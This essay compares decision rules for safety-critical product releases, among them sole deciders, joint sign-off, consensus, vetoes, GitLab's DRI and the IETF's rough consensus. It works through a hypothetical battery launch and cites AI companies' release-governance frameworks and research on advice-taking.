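# One accountable decision-maker or consensus: how technology companies make safety-critical decisions

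## Decision rules, responsibility and accountability

Organisations that make dangerous products need a way to decide when a product is safe enough to release. A decision rule specifies whose agreement a proposal needs before it can go ahead. Companies often describe the choice as one between a named person who hears advice and then decides, and a group that keeps talking until nobody maintains an objection. Aviation, spaceflight and other hazardous industries have decades of experience with both rules, and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice whenever they finish a new model.

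An imaginary company has built a home battery. Four of the five reviewers who examined it are satisfied. The fifth ran the heat tests and saw two of 200 cells get hotter than the design allows, but cannot explain why. The launch is on Monday. The company has already paid for the advertising and loaded the lorries, and someone must now decide whether to launch or delay.

### Who does what

Engineers built the battery and reviewers gave advice on it. Somebody holds the decision to ship, and somebody will have to answer for the result if a garage burns down. These jobs can fall to four different people, yet everyday English covers nearly all of them with the word "responsible". Accountability is the last of them: an accountable person must explain the decision and bear consequences for it, whether or not that person did any of the work. (The law attaches narrower meanings to the word.)

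The familiar tool for keeping the jobs separate is the RACI chart, a grid that lists tasks down the side and gives each person a letter for each task. In *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, R ("responsible") marks the person who does the work, and A ("accountable") marks the person who ultimately answers for it. Each task may have only one A. C marks people who must be consulted, and I marks people who only need to be informed. On the battery company's chart, the engineers would be R, the head of product A, the five reviewers C and the sales staff I. The fifth reviewer would have a right to be heard but could not block the decision, a power for which RACI has no letter.

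People also disagree about what "responsible" and "accountable" mean in a RACI chart. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026) gives the final decision to the accountable person, but its "responsible" people are a small circle of close advisers who debate the options with the decider, a role quite different from doing the work. Coursera's *What is a RACI Chart?* describes the responsible person as the decision-maker. When Greer, Jordan and Sytch polled 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years, half thought the accountable person had the final say and half thought the responsible person did. One partner said the two words translate into a single word in his language. A launch plan that lists the head of safety as "responsible" could therefore lead half its readers to think the head of safety decides.

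The same article gives two examples of the harm such confusion can do. A medical technology company had agreed that its chief executive would decide whether to create a new senior post, with four colleagues present. Twelve executives came to the meeting, argued for 90 minutes and left without a decision. At a venture capital firm, an associate had researched a startup and favoured investing. Greer and colleagues think the associate should have made the decision, but the senior partner dominated the discussions and in effect made it, relying largely on general experience of the sector. The firm did not invest, and the startup later became worth more than a billion dollars. These examples come from the writers' own consulting and teaching, so they show that the confusion happens but not how common it is. They also concern money and posts rather than physical danger, though a safety reviewer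 with the best evidence and the least rank would be in a similar position to the associate.

### The rules compared

Once it is clear who advises and who decides, the decision rule determines what effect an objection has. The table applies six arrangements to the battery example. The five reviewers and their opinions are the same in all six.

| Rule | What a release requires | Result when one of five reviewers objects |
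|---|---|---|
| Sole decider | One named person approves after hearing advice | Release or hold, as the decider judges |
| Joint sign-off | Two or more named people each approve | Hold if the objector is a signatory; otherwise the objection is only advice |
| Majority vote | More than half vote yes | Release, by four votes to one |
| Unanimity | Every member votes yes | Hold |
| Consensus | No participant sustains an objection | Hold for as long as the objector persists |
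| Majority vote with a veto | More than half vote yes and the veto holder does not block | Hold if the objector has the veto; otherwise release |

The last row shows only one combination, but a company can add a veto, the power to block a decision without the power to make it, to any of the other rules. For example, where one person decides on releases, a head of safety may be able to block a release but not order one.

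Consensus and unanimity look similar in the table but work differently in practice. Unanimity requires the fifth reviewer to vote yes. Consensus requires only that the reviewer stop objecting, perhaps because the engineers have agreed to cap the charging speed, or perhaps from weariness. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) reproduces the official definition used by standards bodies. Under it, a group has no consensus while an important section of the people affected keeps opposing the proposal on a matter of substance, but not everyone has to agree. Somebody then has to judge whether two hot cells are a matter of substance and whether one reviewer counts as an important section. A chair who answers no to either question can declare a consensus despite the reviewer's objection. The stricter rule in the table, under which any participant's sustained objection blocks the decision, removes that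 discretion.

Under joint sign-off, a decision needs approval from a short list of specified people. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses this approach in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer review and approve the company's risk report and decide what happens to the development and deployment plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

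The consulting firm Bain & Company promotes RAPID, a scheme that gives one person the decision and some others a veto. The letters stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. People with an input role offer facts and judgments but cannot veto. People with an agree role, such as those in charge of legal compliance, must sign off before a recommendation moves forward. The person who has "the D" makes the decision. RAPID divides roles more finely than RACI because it has a separate letter for the power to block a recommendation.

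The decider can override this block, however. Rogers and Blenko (2006) explain in *Who Has the D?* that someone who vetoes a recommendation must work out an alternative with the recommender or take the dispute to the decider, who can resolve any impasse. If the battery company's head of safety has an agree role and its chief executive has the D, the veto leads to a delay and an argument, but the chief executive can still ship on Monday. A company that wants the head of safety's refusal to be final has to say so separately.

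In many organisations, therefore, one person may have the power to approve a decision while others have the power to block it, so "one person or consensus" is a false choice, and who can approve and who can block are separate questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out another arrangement in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a new model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The board can reverse that decision, but the advisers cannot block it. The framework lets the leadership decide without them and states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", or prevent a decision by prolonging discussion. The leadership also appoints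 the group's members for one-year terms. These details may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Two kinds of error

Under any of these rules, the company can ship an unsafe battery (a wrongful release) or hold back a sound one because of a fault in the test rig that showed up as two hot cells (a wrongful block). Adding people who can say no tends to reduce wrongful releases and increase wrongful blocks. The size of each effect depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how far they share the same blind spots.

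The two errors differ in how much harm they do and who bears it. Much of the harm from a wrongful release falls on customers and their neighbours, and everyone can see the fire. When a product is wrongly blocked, the company bears much of the loss through missed sales, and often nobody learns that the decision was a mistake. The venture capital firm discovered its error only because the startup it had turned down became conspicuously valuable. Wrongful blocks can also harm people outside the company. If the battery would have kept medical equipment running through power cuts, the delay leaves some people worse off, even though no one can identify them.

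Let *p* be the probability that the battery is unsafe, *R* the loss from a wrongful release and *B* the loss from a wrongful block. Releasing the battery has an expected loss of *pR*, and holding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release has the lower expected loss only when *pR* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* is less than *B*/(*R* + *B*). If a wrongful release would do 99 times as much damage as a wrongful block, the company should ship only when the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. Four reviewers who each think the battery 90 per cent likely to be safe would form a majority if asked whether it is probably safe, even though a 10 per cent chance of danger is far above that limit. A company that counts only its own losses in *R* will accept too high a chance of danger.

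The most capable AI models could cause very large losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In it, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule the possibility out, even without direct evidence. This policy will sometimes delay or restrict a model unnecessarily, which is defensible given the size of the potential losses.

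### Reversible decisions and the default

Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. Many technology companies now use a distinction that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos made in a letter to shareholders, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). "Type 1" decisions are one-way doors, consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, and call for slow deliberation. "Type 2" decisions are two-way doors. Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024) reprints the passage in which Bezos wrote that "high judgment individuals or small groups" should make them quickly. His main worry was that large companies apply the slow process to everything and so stop inventing. The letter recommends "deliberation and consultation" for one-way doors, but it doesn't argue for consensus, since a sole decider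 can also deliberate and consult.

The distinction between one-way and two-way doors needs care in safety decisions, because a company can often reverse its action without reversing the harm. A later Amazon shareholder letter gives a more useful definition of a two-way door, as one where the company can go back and find few ramifications, if any. The battery company can undo a change to its charging software overnight, but a change that might cause a house fire is still a one-way door because the company cannot undo the fire. Companies have some power to change which kind of door they face. If the battery company starts with fifty closely monitored homes, it still risks a fire, but it avoids committing itself to thousands of installations based on disputed evidence.

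Holding a product is usually more reversible than releasing it, because a held product can still ship later. But when an opportunity is short-lived, a long enough hold can amount to a refusal. Rogers and Blenko describe, for example, how the drug company Wyeth saw a "perishable" chance to establish an arthritis drug ahead of competitors and moved from a first look at a huge new plant to implementation in six months.

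If the decision-makers fail to decide, the default determines what happens, and it can matter more than the voting rule. Suppose the battery company requires unanimity. If the lorries stay put until all five reviewers approve, one reviewer can prevent the launch. But if the lorries leave on Monday unless all five agree to stop them, the product ships even when four reviewers want to hold it. Under a sole decider, the default applies when that person is absent or puts off the choice. A fixed launch date tends to make release the default without anyone having chosen it.

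When an action might hurt people, a company may want a decision rule that makes it harder to act, such as consensus, provided that the action really is on hold while the decision is stalled. Much business writing on decisions treats a stalled meeting simply as a failure. Rogers and Blenko warn that consensus as a standard can be "an obstacle to action", which is a fair complaint about procurement or brand management.

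OpenAI has recently moved some of its defaults toward stopping work when safety has not been confirmed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Training would then halt if the documentation were missing, although OpenAI presented this as an early guideline and was still working on a framework to codify it. A rule from the previous month is more definite. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), when automated monitoring raises a security alert, the flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The process therefore stops if staff disagree or nobody responds.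 If the alert proves false, OpenAI has lost some working time and can start the process again.

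## One person hears the advice and decides

Several technology companies have their own title for the sole decider. Apple uses "directly responsible individual", or DRI. In *How Apple works*, Lashinsky (2011) drew on dozens of interviews with former employees and others close to the company, and found that the initials were in everyday use there. The DRI's name often appeared on a meeting's agenda, and each action item from the meeting had a DRI's name beside it. Anyone looking for the right contact on a project would ask who the DRI was.

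A DRI of this kind is responsible for a task but does not necessarily make the final decision. Lashinsky described Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, as a corporate dictator who made every critical decision and many trivial ones, including the design of the staff shuttle buses. Jobs also reviewed every product in development with the senior executives each Monday, so a choice he disliked was unlikely to last.

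Apple did hold its owners accountable for failures. After its e-mail and syncing service MobileMe went wrong in 2008, Jobs berated the team for half an hour and named a new executive to run it on the spot. In October 2012 the company removed Scott Forstall, who ran its mobile software. GitLab, a software company that borrowed Apple's idea, uses Forstall in its handbook page *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* as its example of a DRI taking the blame, in this case for a faulty Maps app. *Inside Apple's major shakeup* (Lashinsky, 2012) reports that Apple then divided his duties among four other executives. Neither case shows that having one owner made failure less likely.

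Apple now presents itself to job applicants as less autocratic. It says that the people with the most expertise in an area hold the decision rights for it, and that it wants leaders who will argue with one another during "collective decision-making".

Amazon puts more weight on the owner's attention. Its "single-threaded leader" works full time on one customer problem, usually for years, and is accountable for the results. The person who wrote Amazon's original document on the role explains in *How We Scaled Alexa* (2025) that such a leader can work without staff, only through influence, but cannot have a second job. This rule is sensible for inventing things, but in a safety decision, someone who has worked on a single product for four years may know the most about it and also find it hardest to imagine not shipping it.

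Amazon expects its leaders to "disagree and commit". Under its leadership principles, they must challenge decisions they think are wrong, even when doing so is uncomfortable or exhausting, and then fully back the outcome. Jeff Bezos gave an example in a shareholder letter published in 2017. He doubted that a proposed Amazon Studios programme would be interesting enough and disliked the business terms, but the team disagreed, and he wrote back at once to let them go ahead. In the same letter he recommended making most decisions with about 70 per cent of the information one would like, because a company that is good at correcting its course may lose little by being wrong. He also advised teams whose objectives really conflict to take the dispute to senior management quickly, because otherwise the side with more stamina wins.

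This approach suits a television series, because half-hearted work could sink a good choice and the audience figures soon show who was right. Commitment is riskier for the reviewer who found two hot cells in the home battery. In a later letter, Amazon ruled out hedging and told staff that "I told you so" counts for nothing there. A reviewer who took this seriously might stop looking for further signs of a fault. GitLab's rule is better for a product that might catch fire. The company asks staff to "disagree, commit, and disagree", meaning that they carry out a decision while continuing to argue for changing it.

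Netflix appoints an "informed captain" for every significant decision and avoids committees, which it thinks slow companies down and weaken accountability. Captains must seek out disagreement, which Netflix calls "farming for dissent" in its culture memo, *The Best Work of Our Lives*. Netflix also sought dissent on the memo itself. The latest revision took 12 months and drew more than 1,500 comments from staff, according to Netflix's *Sharing Our Latest Culture Memo*.

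A battery maker should be careful about copying Netflix. Netflix says its managers may intervene to stop a choice that is unethical or could seriously damage the company, so the captain's authority is limited where the stakes are highest. The company also prefers minimising rules to minimising errors, because it regards a lack of creativity as one of the biggest threats to an entertainment business.

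### A launch under GitLab's rules

GitLab's published guide, *Making Decisions*, divides a decision into two phases. In the first, anyone can contribute data and opinions. In the second, the directly responsible individual (DRI) decides without needing anyone's approval. GitLab argues that consensus organisations gather information well but decide slowly, while hierarchies decide quickly on too little information, and that separating the phases gives a company the strengths of both. It also thinks people invite advice more readily when they know they are free to reject it.

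Suppose the battery company followed these instructions for its Monday launch, with the head of product as DRI. GitLab requires a short written proposal in five parts. The head of product starts with the setting, which covers what the company is deciding, by when, and why then. The date is Monday because the company has already paid for the advertising, a reason that seems weaker in writing than it did in conversation. The head of product must also explain why the company couldn't split the decision into smaller ones, which raises the possibility of starting with fifty monitored homes.

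The next part lists the people consulted, including all five reviewers. The alternatives follow: launch in full, launch with a cap on charging speed, start with the fifty homes, or hold for two weeks while the engineers take the test rig apart. The head of product then records a choice and, in the last part, the reasons for preferring it. If the data are poor, GitLab wants the DRI to admit to making a judgment call rather than use weak numbers to justify it.

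The fifth reviewer can read those reasons but cannot demand an answer to any particular objection. GitLab says contributors have to accept that the DRI "doesn't owe them an explanation", and its co-founder Sid Sijbrandij has said that giving input brings no right to feel heard. He worries that DRIs who must win over every contributor will hide their projects to avoid the argument. This rule is in some tension with a form that has a section for explaining the choice, and more so with GitLab's *Team processes*, in which one engineering team tells its members to record the reasoning behind every decision, including the alternatives and the effect on other teams. The two may be compatible if a DRI has to explain a decision once, to everyone, but need not go on explaining it.

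Even so, the rule is hard to defend where a mistake could injure someone. The fifth reviewer knows more about the two hot cells than anyone else, so they are the most likely to notice an error in the head of product's reasoning about them. Writing a reply to each safety objection might take an afternoon. It doesn't give the objector a veto, and a decider who can't think of a convincing reply has learned something useful.

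GitLab might well take this decision away from the head of product in any case. In rare cases it lets someone other than the DRI decide, mostly when an initiative involves three or more departments or could seriously damage the business or its reputation. The battery launch fits that description. The head of product would then argue the case to that person and, if that failed within a reasonable time, disagree and commit. Under the engineering team's own rules, an engineer settles easily reversed matters alone, but a DRI must talk to the team before making a choice that is hard to undo. So GitLab's ordinary procedure, in which one person decides and everybody moves on, is mainly for decisions the company can reverse.

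### Command during an outage

The clearest example of a sole decision-maker in a software company is the incident commander, who takes charge when a service fails. The role comes from the Incident Command System, which American fire agencies created in the early 1970s to coordinate their work at large fires. According to Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander*, software companies have since adopted parts of the system but left out most of its 36 named roles.

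PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a training guide from a company that sells tools for handling outages, makes the commander the highest-ranking person on the call, whatever that person's normal job. Even an intern can be commander after training. The commander asks the experts what is wrong, what the options are and how risky each one is, then proposes a course of action and asks, "Are there any strong objections?" The commander listens to objections but has the final say, then assigns each task to a named person with a time limit. If a senior executive tries to overrule the commander, the commander asks whether the executive wishes to take command. The executive must either take over and have the change announced to everyone on the call, or stop interfering. FEMA's *Incident Commander*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, likewise allows a lower-ranking but more qualified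 person to command.

An invented outage in Google's *Managing Incidents* illustrates why the incident commander role exists. An engineer called Mary is trying to repair a failing service while vice presidents pester her for updates, and she is too busy to tell anyone what she is doing. Another engineer calls in Malcolm, who installs a fix without asking Mary, and the remaining servers fail. In a second version, Mary hands command to Sabrina when the second alarm goes off. Sabrina keeps the record, informs the executives and makes sure that everyone tells Mary what they are changing, while Mary works on the repair. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018) draws the same lesson from experience at Google and elsewhere. One person can usually fill several roles during an outage, but combining incident commander and tech lead is "a recipe for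 trouble".

PagerDuty tells candidates for commander that they do not need deep technical knowledge, so the benefit of the role must come from having one person who sees the whole situation and makes the final decision. This argument for a sole decision-maker differs from the one based on expertise, though people often confuse the two.

Incident commanders also have a strong bias towards action, because an outage keeps doing damage until somebody stops it. PagerDuty teaches that making the wrong decision is better than making none. A company deciding whether to release a product can usually wait, which may be much better than deciding wrongly. GitLab's form of the bias also suits safety work. When the cause of a fault is unclear, GitLab's *Incident Roles* lets responders return any recently changed feature to its earlier setting without asking permission.

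Asking for strong objections needs care outside an outage too. PagerDuty does it to keep everyone from talking at once and to prevent anyone from claiming afterwards that they saw the failure coming. Silence counts as agreement, so someone with a vague worry and two odd temperature readings would probably stay silent and be counted as agreeing.

### The case for a single expert

Companies rarely set out the argument for a sole decider in full. It seems to need four premises:

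- Expertise is uneven. A few people understand a technical question much better than the rest, and a vote counts everyone equally.
- A decision needs one coherent view of the trade-offs. Someone has to weigh cost, delay and danger against each other, and a group of specialists may each look at only one of them.
- Time is short. Reaching agreement takes longer than hearing advice.
- Responsibility shared is responsibility lost. If everyone approved a product, nobody in particular feels obliged to check it.

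The conclusion is that the person who knows most should listen to everyone else, assess the options and decide.

Majority votes can leave a group with contradictory opinions even when each member is consistent. Suppose three managers agree that the battery should ship only if the cells are sound and the fire alarm works. Anna believes both. Ben trusts the cells but doubts the alarm, and Carla trusts the alarm but doubts the cells. The group votes two to one that the cells are sound, two to one that the alarm works, and two to one against shipping. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A single decider can reason badly in other ways, but would probably notice holding those three opinions at once. Emergency services face a practical version of the problem when several incidents happen together. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026) explains that each commander rightly concentrates on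 one scene, so somebody above them has to decide which scene gets the rescue teams first. Slack, the workplace messaging company, adapted the practice for simultaneous outages.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and ran it for more than three decades, wrote of responsibility: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you." D. Brown Management's *Directly Responsible Individual (DRI)* quotes the passage, in which Rickover also says that sharing responsibility with others does not diminish one's own portion. He concluded that unless you can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible.

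Much of Rickover's argument is about duty. If ten officers share responsibility for a reactor, each of them still has all of it. Companies rely on a claim about behaviour, that ten people who share a job will each take less care over it. That claim needs separate evidence. Rickover also wanted people to challenge decision-makers. In a 1982 speech at Columbia University, he told managers to develop staff who could argue forcefully for opposing views as well as their own, and to have important issues put in writing.

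John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the classic experiment on the behavioural claim in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the fit ended, against 31 per cent of those who thought four others could also hear it. PagerDuty forbids commanders to begin a request with "Can someone" because of this effect. But the students were strangers with no assigned roles, so the result supports naming the person who will do each job more strongly than it supports letting one person decide alone. Five reviewers who must each sign a form also know what their job is, even if each may hope that the others checked more carefully.

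The recent business case against consensus is mainly that it takes too long. *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn't Work in the AI Era* (Rosenthal and Zuckerman, Harvard Business Review, April 2026) argues that consensus slows companies down, that information gets distorted as it passes through layers of management, and that companies competing in the age of AI can no longer accept either. It recommends small teams with authority to make their own decisions, and a scheme called OVIS (own, veto, influence, support), in which one person owns each decision, a few people may veto or influence it, and the others support it.

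BCG, the consulting firm that developed OVIS, says a decision should ideally have at most one veto holder, and many decisions should have none. A veto holder must have legal or managerial responsibilities that the decision directly affects. The battery company's fifth reviewer has only expertise to offer and would therefore be an influencer, with the right to object but not to escalate the objection, which seems a serious gap for a safety decision.

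BCG's evidence for the scheme is thin. In a survey of executives, it found a correlation between clear decision rights and above-average revenue growth, but well-run companies may have both. It also describes a media company that used OVIS during a larger reorganisation and cut its technology costs by 15 per cent. Neither finding shows whether the decisions were right or safe.

There is a better argument for keeping vetoes narrow. Bain describes a medical device company whose regulatory staff had to approve marketing brochures and gradually came to rule on everything in them, down to the colours. The company solved the resulting delay by limiting the veto to whether the text complied with federal regulations, so the staff could still block an unlawful claim.

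### How deciders use advice

A sole decider who ignores the advisers gets none of the benefit of having them. Psychologists study this with judge–advisor experiments, in which a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

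If a judge dates an event to 1800, the adviser suggests 1850 and the judge settles on 1815, the advice has a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger tested how people use advice by asking them when historical events happened. Participants moved only around 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, and would have been more accurate if they had given it more weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the conclusion of somebody else's. Participants also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This is a problem for safety reviewers, because doing their job properly means raising some false alarms.

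Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern, with a somewhat higher figure. Phoebe Bailey and colleagues combined more than a hundred data sets in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (2022) and put the average weight at about 0.39. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that such averages hide two habits: people sometimes choose the midpoint between the two estimates, but often they just pick one, commonly their own. Most participants would have done better by always choosing the midpoint.

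In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (2007), Ilan Yaniv and Maxim Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight opinions at once, and the participants tended to disregard the ones furthest from their own. So even with several reviewers, a head of product who already expects to launch would be inclined to disregard one who objects.

Authority seems to make people worse at taking advice. In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), Kelly See and colleagues reported four studies, including a survey in which coworkers rated how well professionals took advice and two experiments in which the researchers varied how powerful participants felt. More powerful people took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. In the last experiment they were also less accurate. A company that makes someone the sole decider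 gives that person power, which reduced advice-taking in these studies.

A decider who gives advice too little weight can still get most of its benefit. Suppose the decider and an adviser are equally accurate, and their errors are unbiased and independent. If the decider gives the advice a weight of *w*, the expected squared error of the final estimate is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² times what either would have alone. An even split reduces the expected squared error by 50%, and a weight of 0.3 reduces it by 42%.

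The loss is larger when the adviser knows more. If the adviser's expected squared error is a quarter of the decider's, the best weight for the advice is 0.8, which cuts the decider's error to 20% of its original level. A weight of 0.3 cuts it only to 51%. But if the expert decides and gives the other person's opinion a weight of 0.3, the error is 21% of that original level, which is almost the best possible. This supports having a single expert decide, because people who decide tend to overweight their own opinion, and that does least harm when their opinion is the best one available.

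People give more weight to advisers they believe are experts, so these figures probably exaggerate the loss. The experiments also use questions about unimportant facts and usually allow no conversation. A reviewer who can show the decider the temperature records ought to have more influence than a stranger whose estimate appears on a screen. If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right about the cause, the obvious remedy is for advisers to share their reasons.

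### A few good judges against the best one

Even if some experts are better than others, a company might do better with several experts than with the best one. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared three ways of getting an estimate from a group: rely on the judge who seems best, average everyone, or rank the judges by some sign of ability, such as accuracy on several recent questions, and average the top few. They tested these methods in simulations and then on 90 existing data sets, which included forecasts by professional economists.

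Relying on the best judge and averaging everyone each worked well in some settings and badly in others. Averaging the five best judges was accurate across a wide range of settings. In three further experiments, Mannes and his coauthors found that people were drawn to individual experts and disliked averages of a whole crowd, but were willing to use a small select group.

Two reasons for the result are that the judge with the best recent record may only have been lucky, and that errors partly cancel when judgments are averaged. If five equally good judges make independent errors, their average has a fifth of one judge's expected squared error, and a lone expert would have to be that accurate to match it. Shared blind spots reduce this advantage. If the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5, the average has 60 per cent of one judge's expected squared error.

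This weakens the argument that, because expertise is uneven, the best expert should decide. One person could still make the decision, because estimating a danger and deciding whether to accept it are separate tasks. The battery company's chief executive could ask all five reviewers to independently estimate the chance of a dangerous fault, then average their estimates and decide alone.

Averaging fails, however, when one judge has evidence that the others lack. Suppose four reviewers put the chance of a dangerous fault at 0.2 per cent and the fifth, who ran the heat tests, puts it at 4 per cent. The average is 0.96 per cent. A company with a limit of 1 per cent would launch, although the only person who saw the cells overheat thinks the chance of a fault is four times the limit. The other four should study the test results before giving their figures. If they still disagree, somebody has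 to judge whether the fifth reviewer has the better reasons.

### Choosing and checking the decider

Whoever picks the expert may know too little to pick well, or may prefer someone who tends to agree with them. Defenders of a sole decision-maker can fairly reply that choosing committee members raises the same problem. They can also recommend choosing experts for their past accuracy, as in the select-crowd research, and doing so before any particular dispute begins. GitLab wants each DRI to have enough seniority and knowledge for the decision in question. These are good rules for routine decisions, but they offer less protection when a chief executive badly wants a release and also appoints the safety expert, who may need reappointing the next year.

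Past accuracy is also hard to observe in safety work. Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them from adequate feedback. Release decisions provide little feedback, because disasters are rare and nobody may ever find out that a product was wrongly blocked. An expert who approves 20 products, each with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, has about a two-in-three chance of having no disasters.

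A company can test its experts on smaller questions whose answers it will learn, such as how hot each cell will run in the next trial. A company that scored these predictions would know more about its experts than most companies do. But someone who predicts temperatures well may be no better than anyone else at foreseeing a kind of failure that has never happened. When a company cannot tell which of its experts is best, it has a good reason to consult several and average their estimates.

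A decision-maker who profits from one of the answers may favour it even when trying to be honest. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock et al., 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same case file, and each participant could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what a judge would award. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, their predictions favoured that side and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, 6 per cent failed. Since accurate predictions earned money, most participants probably believed what they predicted. A head of product whose bonus depends on the launch may likewise read the heat-test report selectively and sincerely believe the conclusion.

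Amazon deals with a similar conflict of interest in hiring. A manager with an empty post has a reason to accept a mediocre candidate, so the company adds a "Bar Raiser" who can veto any hire. According to *'Working Backwards' by Colin Bryar and Bill Carr* (2023), a summary of a book about Amazon's methods, the Bar Raiser can never be the hiring manager, typically comes from outside the team and suffers no penalty if the post stays empty.

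A company could handle a release the same way, with one person who decides and a reviewer from outside the product team who can block it. Some releases would be wrongly blocked, because a reviewer who loses nothing by refusing will sometimes refuse too readily. BCG proposes resolving deadlock by letting the veto holder take the dispute to a superior, which works if the superior has no stake in the launch either.

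## Deciding by consensus

Amazon lets one interviewer from outside the hiring team, the Bar Raiser, block a hire. A consensus rule gives everyone who takes part the same power, so one stubborn or mistaken person can stop a decision. Organisations that rely on consensus have therefore had to settle which objections count and who judges whether an objection has been adequately answered.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

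The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has worked out in unusual detail how to decide by consensus. Anyone can join its working groups. It has no formal members, which leaves no clear way to determine who should vote, so it decides by "rough consensus" instead. In 1992 the engineer Dave Clark said that its participants reject "kings, presidents and voting" and believe in "rough consensus and running code".

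*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), which engineers usually call RFC 7282, gives the fullest explanation of the method. It describes a mistake that working group chairs make. A chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A, and several people object. The chair then asks about format B, and even more people object, so the group seems deadlocked. But every engineering choice has drawbacks, and someone will always prefer another. Resnick recommends asking, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then asking for reasons. People who merely prefer B will mostly stay quiet, which leaves the group with a shorter list of serious problems to examine.

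The objector may persuade the group to change the proposal, or the group may persuade the objector that the problem is tolerable or a matter of taste. If neither happens, the chair can still declare rough consensus, but only after judging that the group understood the objection, considered the consequences of ignoring it and had good reasons to go ahead. The objector should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

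The number of people on each side matters little. Resnick imagines a group in which a hundred people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody replies to the warning, there is no consensus, even if all hundred say the document is ready. In another example, a handful of experts have considered and rejected one member's favourite algorithm, and the member recruits a hundred people, some from sales and marketing, to demand it. If the chair asks each recruit for new information and gets none, the chair may declare a consensus against all hundred. Resnick admits that this would be an extremely hard call, but thinks it is the right one, because otherwise anyone could win by recruiting supporters.

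At the battery company, the fifth reviewer's objection about the two hot cells would delay the launch until somebody addressed it. Four colleagues repeating that they were satisfied would not resolve it. If an engineer showed that a faulty sensor had produced both readings, the chair could approve the launch even if the reviewer remained unhappy. Resnick also says a group must address a substantive issue even if the person who raised it has given up or disappeared.

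This gives the chair a great deal of power. The chair has to know enough about the technology to tell a good answer to an objection from a bad one, and so resembles the sole decider more than the word "consensus" suggests. The main difference is that an IETF chair has to explain a rejection to the person who objected, whereas GitLab's directly responsible individual can reject advice without explaining why to the person who gave it. Much of this protection would disappear if the battery company made its head of product the chair, because someone who wants to launch on Monday would find most answers convincing.

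Resnick was also describing an ideal. At meetings, IETF participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so the chair can gauge support without counting hands. Resnick complains that chairs increasingly treat the louder hum as the winner. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that a draft of his document offered "fundamental enhancements" to IETF practice, although it was presented as only a clarification. Under the older guidelines, the dominant view should prevail, and 51 per cent of a group was too few for rough consensus while 99 per cent was more than enough.

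The IETF has an easier job than a battery maker in one respect, because companies can decline to use a bad standard after it is published, but customers already have a bad battery by the time anyone discovers the problem.

### Ringi and Google

In the traditional Japanese practice of ringi, a junior or middle manager drafts a proposal and sends it round the departments it affects, then up the hierarchy. Each manager who approves it stamps the document with a personal seal. Much of the argument takes place beforehand in private conversations, known as nemawashi, so senior managers seldom reject a proposal that reaches them. Admirers say that decisions take longer to reach this way but are carried out quickly, because everyone who has to do the work has already agreed to it.

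Unlike an IETF mailing list, which preserves objections and the replies to them, a ringi document mainly records who approved. If the fifth reviewer mentioned the hot cells to a manager over lunch and then backed down, the company would have five seals on the document and no record of the concern. The last reviewer can also see all the other seals, which makes refusing awkward and careful reading seem unnecessary.

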